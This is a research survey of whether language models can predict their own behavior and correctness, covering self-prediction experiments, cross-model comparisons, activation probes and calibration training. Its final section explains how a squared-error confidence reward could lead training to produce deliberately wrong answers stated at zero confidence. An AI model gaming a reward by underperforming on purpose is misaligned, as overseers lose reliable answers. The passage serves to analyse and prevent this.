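A model's reply to a given prompt is a fact about the model that researchers can check by running it. If a model can predict its own replies better than another model given the same evidence can, it has access to information about itself that could also inform its stated confidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this by training pairs of models to predict the same behavior.

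### The hypothetical question

Suppose researchers ask a model to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and it writes "Fuji". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its response would be if it received that request. The right answer is "u", but it would be "v" if the model would have written "Everest", so knowing about mountains is not enough to answer correctly.

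The researchers always asked for a property of the response, because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical wording and just complete the sentence. They asked, for example, what the first word would be, whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether its choice in a multiple-choice question would be one of two named options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

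The researchers ran the model on each plain request at a temperature of 0, so that it gave its most probable response, and extracted the property from that response. They then paired the property with the matching hypothetical question to make a training example. The roughly 30,000 examples came from six sets of prompts, which included sentences from Wikipedia and sequences of countries. The tests covered the same properties but used six other sets of prompts, such as sequences of animals. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second character of the animal it would name next in a list.

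Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new sets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may come from the model refusing less often, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and refusals counted as wrong. Even after training, GPT-4o predicted only some properties of its responses better than if it had always given the most common answer, and the third word was not one of them.

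### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

The main experiment adds an outsider. After training Llama 3.1 70B to predict itself, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behavior. They then did the same with the roles reversed. The table gives accuracy on the new sets of prompts:

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
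|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is the more capable model, so lack of general ability does not explain why it predicted Llama worse than Llama predicted itself. More training data would probably not have closed the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

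Self-prediction training might also change the behavior that the model has to predict. To check whether the models had merely become more predictable, Binder and colleagues chose test prompts whose responses were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) raises the related problem that training can make a model's behavior more typical of language models in general. On one set of test questions, models described their own behavior better after such training. But the average behavior of other models, which contains no information about the trained model, also became a better predictor of that behavior. With this effect subtracted, every model tested with the standard training data still showed a gain specific to itself. More typical behavior would also improve an outsider's predictions, so it cannot easily explain why Llama beat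 GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior.

### Predicting how often each response occurs

The result most relevant to confidence is about how often a model gives each of its possible responses. Suppose that when a model continues a list of animals at a temperature of 1, it writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of responses and "e" in 30%. If the model's self-predictions are calibrated, it will answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% when asked what the second character of its response would be.

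The training examples contained only the model's response at temperature 0, which here would be "cat". If the model had learned nothing else about itself, there would be no reason to expect it to answer "e" in 30% of runs.

The researchers took 1,000 new prompts and sampled 20 responses to both the plain request and the hypothetical question. They then averaged the gap between real and predicted frequency across bins, a measure similar to ECE. For the second character of the animals Llama named, Llama's average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it was trained on its own behavior. The gap was 21.3 for the other model trained on Llama's behavior, so that model had learned almost nothing about how Llama's responses varied.

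The advantage was less general than these figures suggest. GPT-4o had it on all four properties tested, but Llama had a clear advantage only for the first word and the second character, and none when predicting whether its choice would be among certain options. That last property comes from multiple-choice questions about facts, which are the closest of the tested questions to those on which people usually want a confidence figure.

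The model also never outputs the 70% probability that it would write an "a". It outputs one letter per run, and about 70% of the letters are "a" over many runs. If its activations give "cat", "bear" and "bat" probabilities in the ratio 6:3:1 and map each animal to its second letter, the model will produce the right letter frequencies without representing any of them as a number. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could also turn the probability of its answer into words such as "I'm 80% confident", but their experiments did not test this.

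### Predicting changed behavior

A model might predict itself from a record of its habits learned in training. If so, its predictions should go out of date when its behavior changes. To test this, the researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,000 plain requests, with no hypothetical questions among them. In the researchers' illustration, GPT-4o continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with Somalia before the extra training and China after it. If asked to predict the second character of its response, it should now say "h", but it would say "o" if it were relying on its old habits.

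On prompts where the behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. GPT-4's results were similar and GPT-3.5's were weaker. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on whatever produces the responses and not only on a stored record. But the experiment did not have another model make the same predictions for comparison, and larger amounts of extra training made the models unable to predict themselves.

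Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar effect in a model that had not been trained to predict its own behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. When they asked what its first word would be, it often gave the word it had learned. They restricted the model's output to the 50 words they had used to make the effect easier to see, but this also made the task much easier.

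### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues speculate that a model predicts itself by self-simulation. Given the hypothetical question about Mount Fuji, the model would first compute what it would write if it had received only the inner request. One of its middle layers would produce something like "Fuji", and later layers would extract the second character. They did not look for these steps in a model's activations.

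Self-simulation would explain several of the results. The predictions would follow the model's behavior when it changed, because the same parts of the network would produce both. They would also vary from run to run much as the responses do. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed when the response was long, since a network can work out one word before it writes anything but probably not a whole story. When asked for the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

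Researchers disagree about whether self-simulation counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that it involves privileged access but deny that it involves a representation of the model's own state. They compare ordinary computer programs, which use the values in their memory, with "reflective" programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A model that simulates "Fuji" and reads off the "u" has used a value without necessarily representing that "Fuji" was its own likely response, or that another mountain was nearly as likely.

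In their work on sampling temperature, Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, but the result may fail their own test, which takes computation into account. Anyone who wants to know the second character of Llama's response can give Llama the plain request, which takes about as much computation as asking it for a prediction and is far more reliable. Binder and colleagues make the same point when they acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses direct requests in place of predictions. Models in that study were poor at estimating what they would have decided under other circumstances, so the researchers let them send the altered prompt to a copy of themselves and read the reply.

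Self-simulation would give a model information about which answers it is most likely to produce, and the model could use this to set its stated confidence, whether or not the process counts as introspection.

### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would change an answer if the user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, reached 76.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have been correct 50% of the time.

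This bears on confidence because a model is presumably more likely to abandon an answer when it is unsure. If Llama had used private information about how firmly it held each answer, it should have predicted its own reactions better than GPT-4o did. Perhaps Llama's reaction depends mostly on features any reader can see, such as the type of question, and GPT-4o learned these from the examples. The reaction may also be hard for Llama to simulate, since it has to work out both its answer and its reply to the challenge.

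The skill did not generalize to other kinds of self-knowledge either. On a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation, training raised GPT-4o's score on predicting its own tokens from 0.26 to 0.41, but raised its overall score only from 0.47 to 0.48.

Models without special training are generally bad at predicting their own behavior. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests that this is because neither pretraining nor common forms of post-training reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), even the most capable models tested had trouble predicting whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. When asked to write a question that they would probably get wrong, nearly all of them wrote factual questions that they could clearly answer. This last test is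 unfair, however, because the models also had to supply the correct answer, and a model that can do that will rarely get the question wrong.

Some positive evidence also comes from models without this training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked models to explain their decisions and measured how much the explanations helped other models predict the first model's decisions in further cases. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the original model could see, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering.

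### Self-knowledge or similarity

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If it predicted its responses by guessing what a language model would typically write, the guesses would still tend to fit its own behavior best. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Binder and colleagues gave both models the same training examples but did not control for how similar the models were. (All three also worked on the temperature experiment.)

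Their own study used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed as little as possible. They measured its preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

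They also asked questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2", averaging over both orders of the sentences to cancel any bias toward the one shown first. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its prompted preferences should correlate more strongly with its own direct preferences than with those of a nearly identical model.

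Across the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. The correlation was not significantly higher within a model than between versions with different random starts. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' direct preferences were, a model's judgments tracked its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

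In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random word sequences, so that models would not agree simply because they all knew the right answer. The results were much the same, and they held for the largest models alone.

The models usually picked the grammatical sentence, so a failure to understand the questions does not explain the low correlations. But the prompts were about English, not the model's own probabilities, so a model with excellent self-knowledge might still answer from what it had learned about grammar. The study is therefore weak evidence that models cannot consult their own probabilities, but better evidence that they don't do so unprompted. A typical request for stated confidence is similar, because it is about how likely an answer is to be correct, not how much probability the model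 gave it. The researchers also acknowledge that larger commercial models might show an effect that theirs did not.

Self-simulation would also make similar models better at predicting each other, so the objection about similarity does not refute Binder and colleagues' result. A near-twin of Llama that simulated its own response would usually be right about Llama too, while GPT-4o would often be wrong. Lindsey reconciles the two studies in roughly this way. He thinks models do predict themselves better than other models do, because each has access to the concepts it has learned, but that they don't need to be aware of their own processing to do so. To measure how much of Llama's advantage similarity doesn't explain, researchers could train a near-twin to predict Llama and compare its accuracy with Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

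### A benchmark without special training

Naphade and colleagues looked for a self-prediction advantage in models as their developers released them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks, and models have to make their predictions without written reasoning:

- The model predicts a particular word of its own response, such as the second.
- It reads a text it wrote and picks, from several similar prompts, the one that produced it.
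- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.
- It predicts how it will decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.

Over the whole benchmark, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). The size of this advantage is less clear. In the results table, a row labeled "Self Introspection" has an average score of 64.2%, while the ten individual models average 63.4%, and five of them score above that row. If the row gives the average of models predicting themselves, the advantage is under one percentage point. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity, and nearly all the models score above 90% on the clue task, so it hardly separates them. The paper shows signs of haste, including a placeholder in its reference list, so its results need replication.

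The ethical dilemmas are the most relevant task because the model states a probability for its own behavior. Naphade and colleagues collected the probabilities the model gave for choosing each option after reasoning, its predictions of those probabilities, and the probabilities it gave when asked to decide at once. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to the probabilities it gave after reasoning than its immediate answers were. They conclude that the model has access to its long-term behavior, which would go beyond what Binder and colleagues found with long responses.

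But more cautious predictions would also produce this result. Suppose a model gives two options 60% and 40% after reasoning, but 95% and 5% when it decides immediately. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these, which the researchers use as their measure of distance, is 0.56. Predicting 50% for each option requires no self-knowledge, yet its divergence from the 60/40 split is only 0.02. The researchers could test this by checking whether the predictions beat a constant 50%, or whether GPT-5.2 predicts its own decisions better than it predicts another model's.

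In Qwen3-32B, attention at layer 60 was spread over more of the text when the model predicted its decision than when it decided immediately. Copying the wider attention pattern into the immediate decision reproduced 24% of the difference between the predicted and immediate decisions. The wording of the question therefore changes how the model processes the dilemma. Attending to more of the dilemma could bring the answer closer to a reasoned one without using any information about the model itself.

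### Why a response is easier to predict than its truth

Binder and colleagues note that the property in their tasks is a simple function of the model's response, while correctness depends on the world. In early experiments, they asked models to predict whether their answer to a question would be correct. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common reply, so the researchers left this property out of the main study.

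For example, by simulating itself, Gemma could predict that its answer to the question about the B58 bus would start with "B" in about three quarters of runs, but the simulation would not show that BMW is the wrong company.

Predicting its own responses still helps a model somewhat to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because answers that vary between runs are more often wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, always with the same answer. Of its 30 errors, 20 are also the same every time and 10 vary. Even if the model predicted its own behavior perfectly and lowered its confidence only for the answers that vary, the right answer would have the higher confidence in only 700 of the 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The other 1,400 pairs would be tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC would be 0.67.

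Knowing more about buses than Gemma does also helps another model judge whether Gemma's answers about them are correct. A model could therefore have an advantage in predicting its own behavior that is too small to matter when judging correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that neither of two large models had an advantage in judging its own answers.

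## Whether a model knows more than an outside observer about its own correctness

A model may have information about its own answers that an outsider lacks, such as a difference in its activations between recalling a name and guessing one. Researchers separate this information from knowledge of the subject by having different models predict whether the same answers are correct.

### An early test with two similar models

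In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK), their trained estimate of whether a model will answer correctly, reflected more than a question's general difficulty. They used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text, and the other on one pass through the same collection plus a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

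The researchers trained each model's P(IK) on that model's own record with trivia questions. They then looked at the test questions that only one of the two models got right:

| | Average P(IK) on 650 questions only A got right | Average P(IK) on 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates for the questions that it alone got right. An estimate of general difficulty would not produce this pattern, but knowledge of past results might. If one of the models had learned in training that it does well on films and badly on sport, an outside observer could have learned the same from its record.

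A second experiment addressed this by training both models on the same record. After training on A's record, both predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863. After training on B's record, B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.872, while A scored 0.846. B's lead of 0.026 may exist partly because B is a better predictor in general. If that helped B equally in both cases, it would account for 0.013 of the lead, and the other 0.013 would come from an advantage in predicting itself. This fits the tie on A's results, where A's advantage in predicting itself would cancel B's general strength.

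### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues ran a similar test on larger models in *Generalized Correctness Models*. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B answered multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects from MMLU, and another model graded their answers against the correct ones. The researchers then trained each model on about 10,000 graded examples of its own performance and, separately, on the same number of the other's. The model had to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the named model was right, and the probability of "yes" was the score. Like P(True), this score is a token probability, not stated confidence.

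In one version, the predictor saw the target model's response. In the other, it saw only the question and had to predict whether the target would get it right. The table gives accuracy and AUROC on questions held back from training:

| Whose correctness | Response | Qwen2.5-72B predicts | Llama 3 70B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hidden | 83.1% / 0.763 | 82.8% / 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | Hidden | 78.2% / 0.753 | 77.6% / 0.747 |
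| Qwen2.5-72B | Visible | 84.6% / 0.838 | 84.4% / 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Visible | 84.4% / 0.875 | 80.7% / 0.788 |

With the response visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because Qwen answered more of the questions correctly (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama) and can catch some of Llama's mistakes. Xiao and colleagues highlight the comparison with the response hidden, where Qwen has no answer to check. Both models then have to predict what Llama is able to answer, and privileged access should give Llama an advantage. But Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate.

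Those two figures are less informative than they look. Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor that always answered "yes" would have been about as accurate as either model. AUROC, which doesn't reward always answering "yes", also showed no advantage for Llama in predicting its own correctness, but Qwen predicted its own correctness somewhat better than Llama predicted Qwen's (0.763 against 0.732).

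A model's advantage in predicting its own correctness is roughly 0.01 in AUROC after separating out general strength, as for models A and B. Two comparisons of smaller models with hidden responses give slightly lower values. All of these values are positive, but differences this small could be noise, and the published tables give no margins of error.

When the response is visible, which is closer to how people usually ask for confidence, the same calculation gives the model judging its own answer a small disadvantage of about 0.015 in both pairs of models where it can be done. This may be because a model checking its own answer relies on the knowledge that produced it and so tends to repeat its mistakes, while an outsider makes partly different ones.

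Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them to predict correctness. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of each model's correctness, including its own. Its AUROC was 0.79 for itself and between 0.82 and 0.84 for each of the other four.

### One predictor for many models

If models have little special information about their own correctness, a single predictor could estimate correctness for many of them. Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It predicted whether Llama 3 70B's responses were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Its calibration error (ECE) was also lower, at 0.025 compared with 0.200.

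Much of this difference probably comes from training, since the P(True) figures come from Llama without training on the task. Llama trained on its own record reached 0.788. But a Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's record did slightly better, at 0.803, with about a ninth as many parameters. The predictor trained on eight models also worked for Qwen3-32B, which was not one of them, with an AUROC of 0.877 compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own P(True).

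To find out what the predictors relied on, the researchers removed parts of the input. These are the AUROCs for predicting the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the eight models:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama 3.1 8B only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

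Correctness is easier to predict from the full response than from the chosen option alone, so the way a model words and explains its answer carries information, available to any reader, about whether the answer is right. Other models' records help even when the predictor is given only the question, which suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions, although the predictor with those records also had many more examples in total. In the version with the chosen option, removing the target model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor ranked answers almost as well without the name.

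### How agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can miss a model's private information. They used probes that read activations at the last token of the question, before the model answers. Earlier studies found that question-only probes can predict correctness, but researchers disagreed about why. Seo and colleagues, for instance, attributed much of the probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

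For each target model, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was right, using the same labels for every probe. They compared a self-probe, which reads the target's own activations, with external probes, which read another model's activations on the same question. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as targets on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems.

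On the full question sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the best external probe on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models' correctness. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An external probe can therefore do well by predicting whether its source model will be right.

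Suppose a target and an outsider answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, only the target is right on 10, and only the outsider is right on 10. The self-probe correctly predicts whether the target will be right on 60 of the 80 questions where both models are right or both are wrong, and on 15 of the 20 where only one is right, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

The external probe has a clearer signal, but of the outsider's success, which it predicts correctly 90% of the time. Where the models agree, it predicts the target's success equally well, getting 72 of 80 questions right. Where they disagree, the outsider succeeds exactly when the target fails, so the external probe is right about the target only on the 2 of 20 questions where it is wrong about the outsider. The self-probe gets 15 of those 20 right, which suggests that the target's activations hold information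 the external probe lacks. This advantage barely shows in the totals, which are 75 for the self-probe and 74 for the external probe.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on the disagreements. An external probe trained only on the disagreements could have learned to reverse the outsider's signal. The self-probe now beat the best external probe on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

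The reported gain on factual questions is about 5%, but this seems to be a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

gain = (self-probe AUROC − external AUROC) ÷ (1 − external AUROC)

If the external probe has an AUROC of 0.50, a gain of 5% brings the self-probe to 0.525. In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the self-probes of the three original models gained 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that their AUROCs on these questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57. At the best layers the gains reached 0.08, but the self-probes stayed below 0.6. The private signal is therefore weak, at least as these probes measure it.

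The advantage was missing in the early layers and appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from retrieving facts from memory. In a related test, they replaced each factual question with a list of the names and nouns in it. Probes on the target's activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance, so much of what they detect seems to be familiarity with the subject. This familiarity can be private because it depends on a model's own training.

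The negative result for mathematics may be partly due to the probe reading the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes its answer. The models answered factual questions in a few words but wrote out full solutions to the mathematics problems. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a solution, the earlier activations may not reflect it.

### Whether the disagreement questions are a fair test

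Similar models tend to disagree on questions near the limits of what they know. The probes are therefore tested on harder questions than most of those they were trained on, and the performance of self-probes might suffer less from this shift for reasons unrelated to private information. Ashuach and colleagues reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the performance of the external probes fell much more.

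This reply overlooks how selecting the disagreements handicaps the external probe. In the example with 100 questions, the external probe got only two of the 20 disagreements right, so a self-probe that guessed at random would have beaten it by getting about ten right. The external probe did so badly because its predictions tracked the outsider's correctness, which is the reverse of the target's on exactly these questions.

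If a self-probe wins because the external probe scores far below chance, the win would still be evidence of private information, since the external probe could hardly score that low without detecting the outsider's own success. But that information would be in the outsider's activations, not the target's. Some of the measured gains may have arisen this way. For Gemma on one factual set, HotpotQA, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.48 for the external probe and 0.50 for the self-probe.

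A third model would make the test cleaner. Researchers could select the questions on which Gemma and Llama disagree, then compare Gemma's self-probe with a probe on Qwen's activations. Qwen might be right or wrong on any of these questions, so selecting them would not automatically make its activations a misleading guide to whether Gemma is right.

### Private information in activations and in words

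Even a strong result from a self-probe would not show that a model uses its private information when it states its confidence. Ashuach and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were. Their probes read activations from before the answer, and when Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3 27B's activations just before its answer, its confidence rating stayed the same.

Small models' stated confidence may also vary too little to convey a weak signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal request, although a measure based on their output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. Ashuach and colleagues mainly studied models of this size. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight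 Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that a model may give useless confidence figures when asked one way and useful ones when asked another.

A direct test would compare models' stated confidence with the best outside estimates of whether their answers are right. Two models of similar accuracy would answer the same factual questions and state their confidence in their own answers. A third model, about as accurate, would read each question and answer and estimate the chance that the answer is right. Researchers would run the third model both without special training, like the first two, and after training it on the first two models' past results. They would then compare the AUROC of each model's stated confidence with that of the third model's estimates, using only the questions where the first two models disagree.

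Adding a self-probe would show whether the model's stated confidence depends on its private signal. If it does, stated confidence should increase with the probe's reading even among answers that the outside observer rated the same.

### The closest existing evidence

No published study appears to have run this full comparison. In the closest one, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For trivia, they took questions from a reading test, SQuAD, removed the passages that contained the answers, and asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer without the passage. For every pair of models, they then checked whether, when only one said "yes", that model was also the one that got the question right.

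Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship, averaged 0.037 over all pairs on the trivia questions. The correlation vanished when only pairs with similar overall accuracy were considered. Differences in overall accuracy can produce a positive correlation without any knowledge of individual questions. For example, a weak model that always outputs "no" will appear self-aware when compared with a strong one that always outputs "yes".

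On a set of competition mathematics problems, the average was 0.072, and the link held among equally accurate models. The link was concentrated in pairs where only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so their replies were based on an attempt.

Moran and Whiting also asked one model 20 times whether it could answer each question, took its share of "yes" replies as its confidence, and compared this with the consensus, the average reply across all the models. The consensus predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven cases, and the seventh was almost a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on trivia, the AUROC was 0.750 for the consensus and 0.622 for the model itself. But the consensus benefits from averaging many different judges, so this doesn't show that any single outsider would have done better than Claude.

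Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's estimate of difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. *Strangers to Themselves* similarly reports that models' descriptions of their own behavior fit other models about equally well. But Moran and Whiting's models gave their judgments before answering, and no outsider judged the answers. A yes-or-no reply also hides small differences in confidence, and the weak signals that Ashuach and colleagues found would probably produce only small differences.

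*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) has more favorable evidence. It scores each question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, and compares attempts only at questions with the same score. Stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across four models and nine benchmarks, so it conveys more than this measure of shared difficulty. However, the score has only four levels, so questions with the same score can still differ in difficulty. An outside observer who read the same attempts might also have spotted the mistakes.

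Other evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence does contain something specific to that model, but that this can make it less accurate. Kim and Kang had models rate several answers to the same question without telling them who wrote each one. When a model had answered a question wrongly, its stated confidence was 4.4 percentage points higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's wrong answer. This preference cannot help a model detect its own errors, but it could help predict whether the model will keep an answer. Kumaran found that adding stated confidence to log-probabilities mainly improves this second kind of prediction. A comparison between a model and outside observers should therefore measure how well each predicts the model's later decisions as well as its correctness.

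## Training models to put their own uncertainty into words

A model's activations may contain information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence leaves out, and researchers have tried to train models to express this information. They either assign a confidence figure to each of the model's answers and train the model to write it, or let the model choose the figure and reward that choice based on whether the answer was right.

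The targets come in three kinds. Take Gemma 2 9B's answer "BMW" to the question about the B58 bus, and suppose that Gemma gets 60% of questions about vehicles right:

| Training target | Value for "BMW" | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of correct answers on this type of question | 60% | Gemma's record on similar questions |
| Correctness of this answer | 0% | Whether BMW makes the bus |
| Token probability or sampling agreement | 76% | How strongly Gemma favors "BMW" |

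Only token probability and sampling agreement are internal to the model, so training on them is the only direct way to teach it to report its own internal state. The other two targets describe the model's performance, which anyone with graded answers can measure.

The training target doesn't determine how a model arrives at its stated confidence. A model trained to predict whether its answers are correct may learn to use an internal signal of uncertainty, because doing so earns more reward. If the target is instead how often its sampled answers agree, the model may learn only that its answers vary more on obscure subjects.

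### Teaching GPT-3 its success rates in arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They divided 21 kinds of problem into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written, and labelled each question with GPT-3's success rate on its sub-task. An easy product such as 10 × 10 could get a low confidence label because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplications.

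Arithmetic is a good test because GPT-3 is much worse at it than people are, so copying people's confidence would produce figures that are far too high. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3 chose among five confidence levels. Names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better for these levels than words like "low" and "high". GPT-3 must have learned what the names meant from the training labels, since people don't use "sam" to express confidence.

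The training problems involved addition, subtraction and related tasks such as rounding. The researchers then tested GPT-3 on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Its median success rate was 21% on the training tasks but 65% on the questions with several right answers, so it had to state higher figures there than it had usually seen in training. These are the Brier scores:

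| Confidence signal | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| The same figure for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best signal on the questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving the same figure for every answer, and GPT-3's token probabilities did better without any training. Its advantage on the first set suggests that GPT-3 had learned to do more than write out its token probabilities.

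Lin and colleagues also checked whether simple surface cues could explain the results. They trained a classifier on the number of digits, the operator and the number format, and compared it with the version of GPT-3 that used five confidence levels. GPT-3 had the better Brier score on multiplication and division (0.127 against 0.177), but the two almost tied on the questions with several right answers (0.290 against 0.297). The classifier was also at a disadvantage because the test problems used operations it had never seen in training, so it had no way to learn what any reader knows, that multiplication is harder than addition. The check therefore rules out a few crude cues as the explanation, but GPT-3 may still have judged the difficulty of the questions as an informed outsider would.

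A few-shot experiment gives better evidence that GPT-3 already had useful features before training. When GPT-3 was given 50 labeled examples in its prompt and no training, its confidence was almost as well calibrated as after training. Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the tasks and difficulty levels, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them what makes a problem hard. More likely, the examples showed it which of its existing features to use. Those features could represent GPT-3's own uncertainty, or they could represent how hard a problem is in general, which would also transfer to new kinds of problem.

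### Why a squared-error reward favors the true probability

Training on the correctness of each answer doesn't require anyone to sort questions into types. The model answers and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and training penalizes it by (*q* − *a*)², where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

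The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The logarithmic rule, which gives a reward of log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper.

Here *p* is the probability of being right, conditional on the information the model uses to choose its figure. Suppose that half the questions on a topic have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance. A model that cannot tell them apart gets its lowest average penalty by stating 60% every time, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that can tell them apart and states 90% or 30% accordingly has an average penalty of (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.15.

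The reward is the same however the model separates easier questions from harder ones. In a set of questions about film, for example, the easier ones might be about who directed a film and the harder ones about when it came out. A model that relies on the words "What year" gains the same 0.09 as one that relies on an internal signal of doubt.

Once a model uses such a cue, a weak internal signal adds little. If the signal could split the 90% group into equal halves with chances of 98% and 82%, using it would reduce the average penalty by only another 0.003. A calibration reward therefore does little to train the model to find private information that adds only slightly to what any reader can see.

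### Rewards that a model can game

A squared-error penalty on its own creates a problem if training can also change the answers. An answer with a 40% chance of being right costs 0.24 on average, even with perfect calibration. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% costs nothing. To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer:

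reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

For a calibrated model, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The honest attempt now earns 0.16 and the deliberate error earns 0. The average reward rises with *p*, so the answer most likely to be right always earns the most on average. The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this, because its penalties have no limit. With the same one-point bonus, the honest attempt would earn about −0.27 on average, which is worse than the deliberate error.

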